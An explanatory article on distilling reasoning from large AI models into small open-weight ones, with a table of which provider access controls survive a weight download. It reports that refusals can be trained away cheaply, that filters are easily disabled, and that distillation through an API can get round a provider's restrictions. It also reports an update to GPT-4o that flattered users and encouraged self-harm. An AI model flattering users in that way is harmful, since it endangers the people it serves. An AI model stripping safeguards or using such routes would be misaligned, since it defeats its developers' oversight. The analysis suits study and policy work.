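# Distilling Reasoning from Large AI Models into Small Open-Weight Ones, and What It Does to Access Controls

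## Models, weights and the controls that depend on access

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers now use distillation to transfer step-by-step reasoning, which first became strong in large, expensive models, to models small enough to run on a laptop, and some publish the resulting models for anyone to download. The companies that own the strongest models mostly keep them on their own servers, where they can decide who uses them, for what and at what price. They can't control the use of a student running on somebody else's computer in this way, even if its teacher stays on their servers.

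### From tokens to reasoning traces

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software generates a chatbot's output by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text.

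The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the units it feeds. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which by its figures have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters respectively. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run the model.

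Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Learning to predict text can teach a model other skills. Hanada (2026) gives the example of translation in *Deep Learning for Physicists*: web text contains English phrases with their French equivalents beside them, and a model that can translate will predict such text better than one that can't. Pre-training also accounts for most of the computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

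Later stages start from the pre-trained model and cost far less than pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further to reproduce example texts, such as questions paired with good answers. This can take surprisingly few examples. In the LIMA experiment, which Hanada describes, researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs, where an earlier project had used about a million. They argued that the model had already gained nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that the examples only helped it use that knowledge. LIMA tested answers to ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how many examples a model needs for hard mathematics. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure rewards good attempts. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers,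 so nobody has to grade them by hand.

This later training produces reasoning models. In February 2025, Hanada asked ChatGPT for the price of one orange if five apples cost $15 and someone who buys six apples and two oranges with $50 gets $20 back. When told to answer without showing any reasoning, ChatGPT replied $5, which is wrong. When told to explain, it worked out that apples cost $3 each, so six cost $18, and that the buyer spent $30 in all. That left $12 for two oranges, or $6 each, which is right. Writing out the steps helps because each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so once the model has written "$18" it can use that figure in the next step. Without the written steps, the model has to do the whole calculation before the first token of the answer.

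The user in that exchange had to ask for the working, but developers train reasoning models to write it without being asked. Hanada gave the same puzzle, with no request for an explanation, to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model did the arithmetic, checked it, solved the problem again with algebra, and then answered $6. Text like this, written before the final answer, is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Traces make each answer slower and more expensive to produce, and they sometimes wander or repeat themselves. They also contain much more than the final answer, because each trace is a worked example, much like the ones that developers use for fine-tuning.

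### One request by two routes

Companies can share a model to different degrees. A model may stay entirely in-house, or outsiders may use it through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the provider's servers and get text back. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. In all these cases the weights stay on the provider's side. With an open-weight model they don't: anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. (People often call such models "open source", but many developers who release weights keep the training data and code to themselves.)

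Suppose a programmer wants to find security flaws in a piece of software using the API of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Before sending any request, the programmer must accept the terms of service and create an account. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that some uses also require a government-issued photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. The company may ban an account created from an unsupported location.

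When a programmer's request arrives, the provider can charge for it, usually by the token, keep a copy, and cap how many requests one customer sends. It can also run a filter over the text and block it before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because its developers trained it to turn down certain kinds of work. If the model does answer, it first writes a reasoning trace, and the provider chooses whether to show the programmer the whole trace, a summary of it, or only the answer. A second filter can check the output before it is sent. Afterwards, the provider can look for patterns across thousands of requests that seemed harmless individually, and close the accounts that sent them.

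The provider can also change the model itself, or switch it off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one.

In a much blunter case, Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, barring every foreign national from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic disputed the grounds but concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, and did so that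 day. On June 30, in a message that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day. The order worked because every copy that customers were using sat on servers under one company's control.

Suppose the programmer puts the same request to gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI doesn't serve this model through its API or ChatGPT, so the programmer downloads the weights, under a permissive licence and a usage policy, and runs them locally. A device with 16 gigabytes of memory is enough, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, while the larger gpt-oss-120b needs a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Because the request never leaves the programmer's machine, OpenAI can't bill for it, log it or learn that it happened. The programmer also sees the full reasoning trace.

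OpenAI trained both models to refuse certain requests, and this protection stays with the file whether it runs on a laptop or a server. Users can leave out external filters or, as Casper and colleagues note, trivially disable them. The trained refusals aren't hard to remove either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. OpenAI evidently expected people to try this, because its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for harmful biological and cyber tasks before the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records their conclusion that even then the model fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability. The case for releasing it therefore rested on what the model couldn't do even without its refusals,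 which is sensible if the refusals may not last.

A developer also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face could delete its copy, which would stop many casual users but would not affect copies that people had already saved or posted elsewhere. Another company can also run the open weights on its servers and sell access. That company has an API provider's usual powers over its own customers, but a customer who dislikes its restrictions can run the same weights through another host or on their own hardware.

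### Which controls survive a download

An access control is any measure that determines who may use a model, what they may use it for, and what they can see. We can infer from the two routes five controls that a provider operates, and governments add their own.

| Control | While the weights stay with the provider | Once anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The provider charges for use | Gone; the user pays for hardware and electricity |
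| Account and regional checks | The provider identifies customers and turns some away | Gone |
| What the user is shown | The provider can shorten or hide the trace | Gone; the user sees everything the model writes |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, filters, monitoring, bans | Refusals remain until someone trains them away; the provider's filters, monitoring and bans are gone |
| Contract terms | A breach can cost the customer the account | A licence may still bind the user, but the developer has no account to close and will seldom see the breach |
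| State rules on chips, training compute and release | A government can restrict hardware or training, and can order a provider to suspend a model | Hardware and training rules still apply to the next model; release rules come too late for this one |

The gaps in the right-hand column attract many users to open-weight models. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a small research group can adapt a model to a language that no large company serves. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the risks, say that freedom from central control is key to the benefits of open-weight models. A US Commerce Department agency took a similar view in 2024, concluding that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act later.

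State rules differ from the other entries in the table because some of them never depended on a provider's servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for relying on those rules. It says weights are more like encryption software than centrifuges, because people can copy the files instantly, so governments should put their checks on hardware, which is physical and which inspectors can verify. This is persuasive for training a very large model, which takes thousands of chips, but less so for running a small one on a 16-gigabyte device, because such hardware is everywhere.

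Everything in the right-hand column applies to models whose developers chose to publish the weights. A company that keeps its weights private would seem to keep every control in the table, as long as nobody steals them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Distillation complicates this because it doesn't require access to the weights.

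### Where distillation came from

Distillation is older than chatbots and began as a way to save money. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, traces it to work on "compact approximations" in 2005 and "model compression" in 2006. The 2006 work, by Rich Caruana and collaborators, showed that one small model could reproduce what a large group of models had learned, which mattered because running the whole group for every user cost too much. The name came from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), in which three Google researchers trained small networks to match the probabilities that a larger one gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from the correct labels alone and 74 when it also learned to match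 the large network's outputs.

They then removed every 3 from the examples they used to train the student. After they adjusted a single number that governed how readily it answered "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what 3s look like from the teacher's scores for other digits, which showed, for example, which 2s looked a little like 3s.

Hinton and colleagues thought a conceptual block had held the method back: people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move to a network with different parameters. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of weights. On that view, someone who can put enough questions to a model can copy part of what it knows without access to its weights. But the researchers held both the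 teacher and the student and could read every output probability, while an API customer generally gets only text.

The dispute over distillation is about whose model serves as the teacher and who agreed to it, not about the technique itself. Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, but it also calls the technique "widely used and legitimate" and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A provider can guard its weights perfectly and still has to send out answers, because it sells them. If those answers can be used to train another model, it is unclear what a provider still controls by restricting access to its own.

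## Training a student on the teacher's written solutions

The simplest way to distil reasoning is to have the teacher solve many problems in writing and then fine-tune the student on the solutions. The student's developer needs only text from the teacher, which it can buy through an API.

### The recipe

The developer starts by choosing problems, preferably hard ones whose answers a program can check. Competition mathematics and programming suit this well, and most published work uses them. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including old mathematics contests, law school admission tests and the probability section of Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics.

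The developer then sends each problem to the teacher and saves the reasoning trace and the answer. Software picks the teacher's tokens partly at random, so if the developer sends the same problem several times, the solutions differ, and some are right and some wrong.

A checker decides which of the teacher's solutions to keep. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program can compare it with the known answer, and code must pass a set of test cases. The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), adds that when no simple rule could settle whether an answer was right, DeepSeek's researchers had another of the company's models, DeepSeek-V3, judge it against the reference answer. They also discarded solutions that were hard to read because they mixed languages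 or had long paragraphs. Because the checker mainly tests the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake can still pass.

Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student to reproduce the remaining solutions, with each reasoning trace coming before its answer. The student is nearly always a model whose pre-training someone else has already paid for.

Discarding the teacher's wrong answers makes the student's examples more reliable than the teacher is. If the teacher solves a problem once in four attempts, the student trains only on the successful attempt. Muennighoff and colleagues, however, deliberately kept wrong solutions because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. Their student still improved a great deal, although their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the final 1,000 examples correct.

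A student model learns much more from the teacher's reasoning trace than from the answer alone. *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention* (Chen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained on short arithmetic word problems. TinyLlama solved 14.5% of the test problems when it learned from the answers alone, and 59.5% when it also learned to write out the working of a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

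### Two ways to score the student

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from a target. The original form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as the target, but most developers distilling reasoning use the teacher's written solutions.

The first comes from Hinton and colleagues' work with handwritten digits. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate. Hinton and colleagues turn the scores *z* into probabilities with this formula, where *T* is a setting called the temperature:

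$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At the usual temperature of 1, a confident teacher may give a wrong candidate a probability of one in a million and another wrong candidate one in a billion. The ratio between them tells the student something about how the teacher sees the problem, but numbers that small barely affect the loss. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, so the unlikely candidates count for more. If the teacher's softened probabilities are *p* and the student's, at the same temperature, are *q*, the loss is

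$$L_{\text{soft}} = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

The factor *T*² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which weakens the training signal by roughly that factor. This correction matters when a developer combines this loss with an ordinary one on correct labels. The best temperature depends on the student. Hinton and colleagues used 20 in their main digit experiment but got the best results with a much smaller network between 2.5 and 4. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

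The second loss uses only the tokens that the teacher wrote. For a problem *x* and a solution made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

For each token in the teacher's solution, the procedure takes the probability that the student gave that token based on the tokens before it. It then adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is the negative log-likelihood, which ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning also minimise.

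In the earlier puzzle about apples and oranges, suppose the trace has established that two oranges cost 12 dollars, and the next token is the price of one orange. For simplicity, suppose only three tokens are possible: "6", "5" and "12". The teacher's raw scores for them are 4, 2 and 0. The student's are 1, 2 and 0, so it favours the wrong answer, "5".

| Next token | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Student, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 2 | Student, *T* = 2 |
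|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 0.867 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.307 |
| "5" | 0.117 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.506 |
| "12" | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

With softened probabilities at a temperature of 2, the sum is −(0.665 ln 0.307 + 0.245 ln 0.506 + 0.090 ln 0.186), or about 1.10, and multiplying by *T*² gives 4.41. The sum is lowest, at about 0.83, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training therefore moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including those for the less likely options.

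With only the text, the student's developer sees that the teacher wrote "6" but not what probabilities it gave the alternatives. The student gave "6" a probability of 0.245, so the loss for that token is −ln 0.245, or 1.41, and it falls towards zero as the student becomes more certain of "6". If the teacher then wrote a full stop and an end marker, to which the student gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the loss for all three tokens would be 1.41 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.74. The loss for a real trace is the sum of thousands of such terms.

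### Why text is enough

The second loss uses only the one token the developer received, but its average over many replies reflects the probabilities the teacher computed for every token. Suppose the developer gave the teacher the same half-finished sentence a thousand times at a temperature of 1. The teacher would write "6" about 867 times, "5" about 117 times and "12" about 16 times. The average text loss over those replies would be 0.867 × 1.41 + 0.117 × 0.41 + 0.016 × 2.41, or 1.31. Someone who could read the teacher's probabilities would calculate exactly the same sum at that temperature.

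The teacher's text is a sample from its hidden probabilities, and with enough samples a student can learn the same thing from either. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, set this out for whole sentences, in work on machine translation:

$$-\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\ln q(y \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\ln q(y \mid x)\right]$$

Nobody can compute the left-hand side, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. The right-hand side is an average over texts that the teacher writes, so a developer can estimate it by collecting some. (If the developer discards wrong answers first, the same argument applies to the teacher's probabilities over correct solutions.)

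Kim and Rush took a cruder shortcut by training the student on a single translation per sentence, the most likely one their search could find. On average, that translation accounted for about 1% to 2% of the teacher's total probability. This student still translated English to German better than one trained on the teacher's word-by-word probabilities, and the two did about equally well from Thai to English. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

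Text carries less information per example than the teacher's softened probabilities. Hinton and colleagues point out that a student can learn from much less data when it has those probabilities, so a developer who has only text needs more of it. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) notes that in machine translation, generating the teacher's text can take most of the computing that distillation requires. An API customer pays for this text by the token.

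Training on text, however, works between models that have little in common. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods that match probabilities need the teacher's raw scores and assume that teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. A student that trains on text can divide it in its own way, so a model from Meta's Llama family can learn from a DeepSeek model.

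Experiments by Chen and colleagues give some idea of what deeper access would add. Their method also copies the teacher's attention patterns, which are internal numbers that record which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step. An API doesn't return these numbers. With this method, TinyLlama scored 68.5% on the arithmetic problems, compared with 64.5% for the best text-only method they tested and 14.5% for training on answers alone. With a different teacher and student, copying attention patterns added only 1.5 percentage points. The problems were easy and the students weak, but nearly all the improvement came from text that any customer who can see the full trace could save.

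### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration of this method in January 2025, when it released R1 and six smaller models that it had trained on R1's solutions. DeepSeek owned R1, so it didn't need anyone's permission to use its solutions.

The teacher had learned to reason mostly by trial and error. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and the required format without scoring the reasoning itself. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's score on the AIME 2024, a 30-problem American competition for strong secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its reasoning traces grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand readable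 examples, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a large set of selected solutions, and applied reinforcement learning again.

DeepSeek trained the students on the same large set. It held 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Nearly half were mathematics and about a quarter were programming. About 178,000 were general tasks such as writing and translation, for which DeepSeek partly reused older data. The reasoning traces came from a version of R1 taken after the first round of reinforcement learning, so the students learned mainly from an earlier model than the R1 that people could download.

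DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from the Llama family, going through the examples two or three times. They didn't use reinforcement learning on the students, although they expected it to help. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over many attempts. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, generally easier than the AIME's.

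| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Distilled, 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| Distilled, 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 |
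| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | – | 9.3 | 74.6 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then a well-known commercial model, on both mathematics tests. It did worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and a programming test, so the results show how well mathematics in particular transfers. GPT-4o also wasn't a reasoning model and wrote far less working before answering.

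The researchers then tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. They gave the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. Each step used 512 attempts, so the model made over five million attempts in total. It scored 47.0% on the AIME and 91.6% on MATH-500. The distilled model, trained only to imitate about 800,000 finished solutions, scored 72.6% and 94.3%, and it also did better on science and programming.

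In their early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters gained little on the AIME from reinforcement learning and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained this way later scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of that model. This was still far below the 55.5% scored by the distilled student of the same size, which started from a newer version of the Qwen model.

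The comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher. DeepSeek says R1-Zero, R1 and the 800,000 examples took 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 294,000 dollars at an assumed rent of two dollars an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported this as 300,000 dollars. The total excludes pre-training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and training the students. Creating the examples took only 5,000 of the 147,000 hours, or about 10,000 dollars. Once a strong teacher exists, its solutions are cheap to produce, and a developer who can get them doesn't have to pay for the expensive search that found them. But DeepSeek argued that going beyond what existing models can do may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

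Newer small models have since caught up with several of these scores. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, measured 91.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. That is above the 8-billion-parameter student's score and just below the 7-billion-parameter student's. They cut the model's reasoning off at 8,192 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed its students up to 32,768 tokens per response. MATH-500 also has little room left to show improvement, since R1 itself scored above 97%.

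### A thousand examples or a million

Collecting 800,000 checked solutions takes many requests, which a provider could notice and charge for. A few weeks after R1 came out, two groups argued that about a thousand solutions would be enough.

Muennighoff and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, through its API, to generate a reasoning trace for each of their 59,029 questions. They removed failed requests, badly formatted questions, and any question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these questions and traces took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. That would cost about 14 dollars at the rental price DeepSeek assumes for its similar chips.

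The student, s1-32B, solved 50.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, up from 26.7% before the fine-tuning. The teacher solved 60.0%. The researchers then raised the student's score to 56.7% with a method they call budget forcing. When the model generates the marker that ends its trace, the software replaces that marker with the word "Wait", and the model often then finds its own mistake.

Choosing the examples well made a large difference. On a 30-problem test, a student trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 50.0%, compared with 36.7% for one trained on 1,000 random examples and 26.7% for one whose examples covered many subjects without regard to difficulty. A student trained on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 chip-hours, scored 53.3%, one problem more than the student trained on the selected thousand. The researchers' confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20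 points better, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the other 58,000 examples helped.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, went further in selecting problems. They began with tens of millions, removed those that a small mathematics model could solve, and then removed those that R1 and similar models solved too often. A model trained on the remaining 817 scored 57.1% on the AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Some of the solutions were official ones, so this isn't pure distillation. The paper compares these scores with 6.5% and 59.2% for an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many examples. That model is a weak baseline, because the Qwen model that Muennighoff and colleagues started from scored 26.7% on the AIME with no extra training.

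Guha and colleagues (2025) instead assembled about a million examples for their OpenThoughts project. Muennighoff and colleagues collected scores for s1 and other students of the same size, which help show how much larger training sets might improve results.

| Student, 32 billion parameters | Teacher | Examples | Student on AIME 2024 | Teacher on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without budget forcing | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
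| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 79.8 |
| R1 distilled | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

Sky-T1 was trained on 17 times as many examples as s1 but did worse, probably in part because its teacher was weaker. The fairest comparison is between the two students of R1. The one trained on 800,000 examples scored 9.3 points higher than the one trained on 17,000, a difference of about three of the 30 problems. So the first thousand or so examples seem to bring most of the improvement, and hundreds of thousands more bring a smaller gain that a frontier developer may still want. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match the R1 student trained on 800,000.

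Students may also differ in ways that accuracy scores don't show. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) found that s1-32B's confidence in its AIME answers separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the 32-billion-parameter R1 student's did. This matters to anyone deciding when to trust the model.

Even the large version is affordable. Training on 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, so if cost grows in proportion to the number of examples, training on 800,000 would take over 5,000 chip-hours, or about 11,000 dollars at the same rent. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences in trace length and in the number of passes through the data. DeepSeek hasn't published what it cost to train its students.

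### What the student already has to know

A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics. Both groups extend the LIMA researchers' argument from ordinary chat to reasoning. They argue that the examples only get the student to apply what it learned in pre-training, by writing long, careful traces. Ye and colleagues call their examples "cognitive templates". They point out that Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while by their count Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone. On this account, the same thousand examples would have achieved much less with a model from a few years earlier.

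The s1 result fits this well. Nearly half the solutions were wrong and the student still improved by 23 points, so it was probably not learning facts from them. DeepSeek's table also suggests this. The 7-billion-parameter student beat the 8-billion one on both tests after training on the same examples, and the obvious difference is that the smaller one started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

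Pre-training may also include some unplanned distillation, so a student that needs only 1,000 examples today may already have been trained on many others. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the model had been trained on a significant amount of reasoning text before reinforcement learning began. For a cleaner test, they chose the older Qwen mathematics model because it came out before OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model.

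This limits what we can conclude from the small training sets. Both headline results are for mathematics, where recent open-weight models have had plenty of pre-training, and s1 used a fairly large student. In a field the student saw little of in pre-training, a thousand traces would have little knowledge to draw out, and the developer would have to supply that knowledge too. Where the student already has the knowledge, a cap on requests isn't much of an obstacle. Muennighoff and colleagues made some 59,000 requests to get their thousand examples, but Ye and colleagues filtered with models that anyone can download, and a developer could do the same before sending the teacher any questions.

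### Rewriting traces to suit the student

Reinforcement learning rewards a teacher for reaching the right answer, so its traces are not necessarily good training material for a student. A typical trace from R1 contains approaches that the model tried and dropped, which Luo and colleagues call failed steps. To test how these steps affect a student, they took R1's solutions to a public set of mathematics problems and made two groups of 10,000, one in which every trace had failed steps and one in which none did. They trained three different students on each group. The students trained on traces without failed steps generally scored higher and wrote shorter answers.

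Most of a trace with a failed step is still useful, so Luo and colleagues trained a separate small model to rewrite the reasoning in such traces while keeping the final answer. During training, this rewriter gets a higher reward if the student could have predicted the new wording without seeing the original, and if the rewritten trace leads the student towards the same answer as the original did. The reward drops to zero if another model finds a failed step in the rewritten trace, or if the text reveals that it is a rewrite. Traces without failed steps go into the training set unchanged. Luo and colleagues report that students trained on this mixture outperform students trained on the raw traces, with substantial gains on types of problem outside the training set.

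This seems to conflict with s1, which favoured long traces and got better answers by adding "Wait". Student size may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues focus on models below about 10 billion parameters, which earlier work found often learn more from short, simple reasoning, and s1-32B is over three times that size. Going back over a step can also help a model solve a problem, even if the teacher's dead ends are poor training material.

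Students also learn to be long-winded from their teachers. Silvestri and Cetin address this after distillation by using a frozen copy of the model as its own teacher. The copy is given a complete reasoning trace, while the student is given only the beginning of it, cut off at a random point. The student is then trained to give the answer the same probabilities that the copy does. With only 256 tokens of reasoning allowed, this raised Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 54.7% to 86.3%. But on one set of difficult mathematics problems, with the full 8,192 tokens allowed, the score fell from 34.2% to 24.2%.

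Neither method requires querying the original teacher again. Silvestri and Cetin's model learns from itself, and Luo and colleagues used a published collection of R1's traces. Once the teacher's text is available, a developer can keep improving it as training material without sending another request to the teacher's provider.

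## Training a student on its own attempts, scored by the teacher

A student that learns from written solutions is trained only on text that the teacher would write. When it later solves problems alone, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. The teacher's solutions contain few examples of how to recover from such mistakes. R1's traces include corrections, but they correct R1's errors, which may be quite different from those of a much smaller model.

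### How mistakes build up

Suppose a student gets each step of a solution right 99.5% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer. It has about a 90% chance (0.995²⁰) of finishing a 20-step solution correctly, and about a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) for a 200-step solution.

This calculation assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the student never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption is quite true. Reasoning models often go back and fix their mistakes, which makes 37% too pessimistic. But a student that has just made a mistake is continuing from text unlike anything in its training, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too.

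Recovery makes a large difference. If the student never recovers from its first mistake, an average of 74 of the 200 steps come at or after that mistake. If it always recovers immediately, the average number of bad steps is one (200 × 0.005). *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the general result that, in the worst case, the total effect of small errors grows with the square of the task's length. This result comes from work on DAgger, a 2011 method for training programs to imitate an expert. DAgger reduces this growth by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. It works if the expert knows how to recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can pick this up.

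### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for how a model chooses its next action, and "on-policy" means that the current version of the student generates the training text. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) describes a simple version.

The student first writes an attempt at a problem, and the software records the probability that the student gave each token it chose. The developer then runs the teacher over the finished attempt to find the probability that the teacher would have given each of those tokens at that point. If *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's, the score for token *y*ₜ is

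$$A_t = \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) - \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Training then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student writes new attempts, and the process repeats.

In the puzzle about apples and oranges, the student assigned a probability of 0.665 to the wrong price, "5", and the teacher assigned it 0.117. The score is ln 0.117 − ln 0.665, or −1.74, if the student writes "5", and +1.26 if it writes "6".

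The student writes each attempt, and the teacher only scores it. The teacher can process a whole attempt in one pass, whereas writing takes a pass for every token, so the smaller and cheaper model does the slow part. The scores also show roughly where an attempt went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The tokens that began the misleading phrases got the lowest scores. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

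### Forward and reverse KL

The average score measures how far apart the two models are. In the puzzle, the average over the student's own choices is about −1.00, and with the sign reversed this is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On-policy distillation minimises its sum over the student's attempts:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \frac{q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}\right]$$

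Forward KL swaps the two models and averages over the teacher's choices instead. Training on the teacher's written solutions minimises forward KL, because the text loss differs from it only by a constant. For a single choice among options *v*, the two are

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

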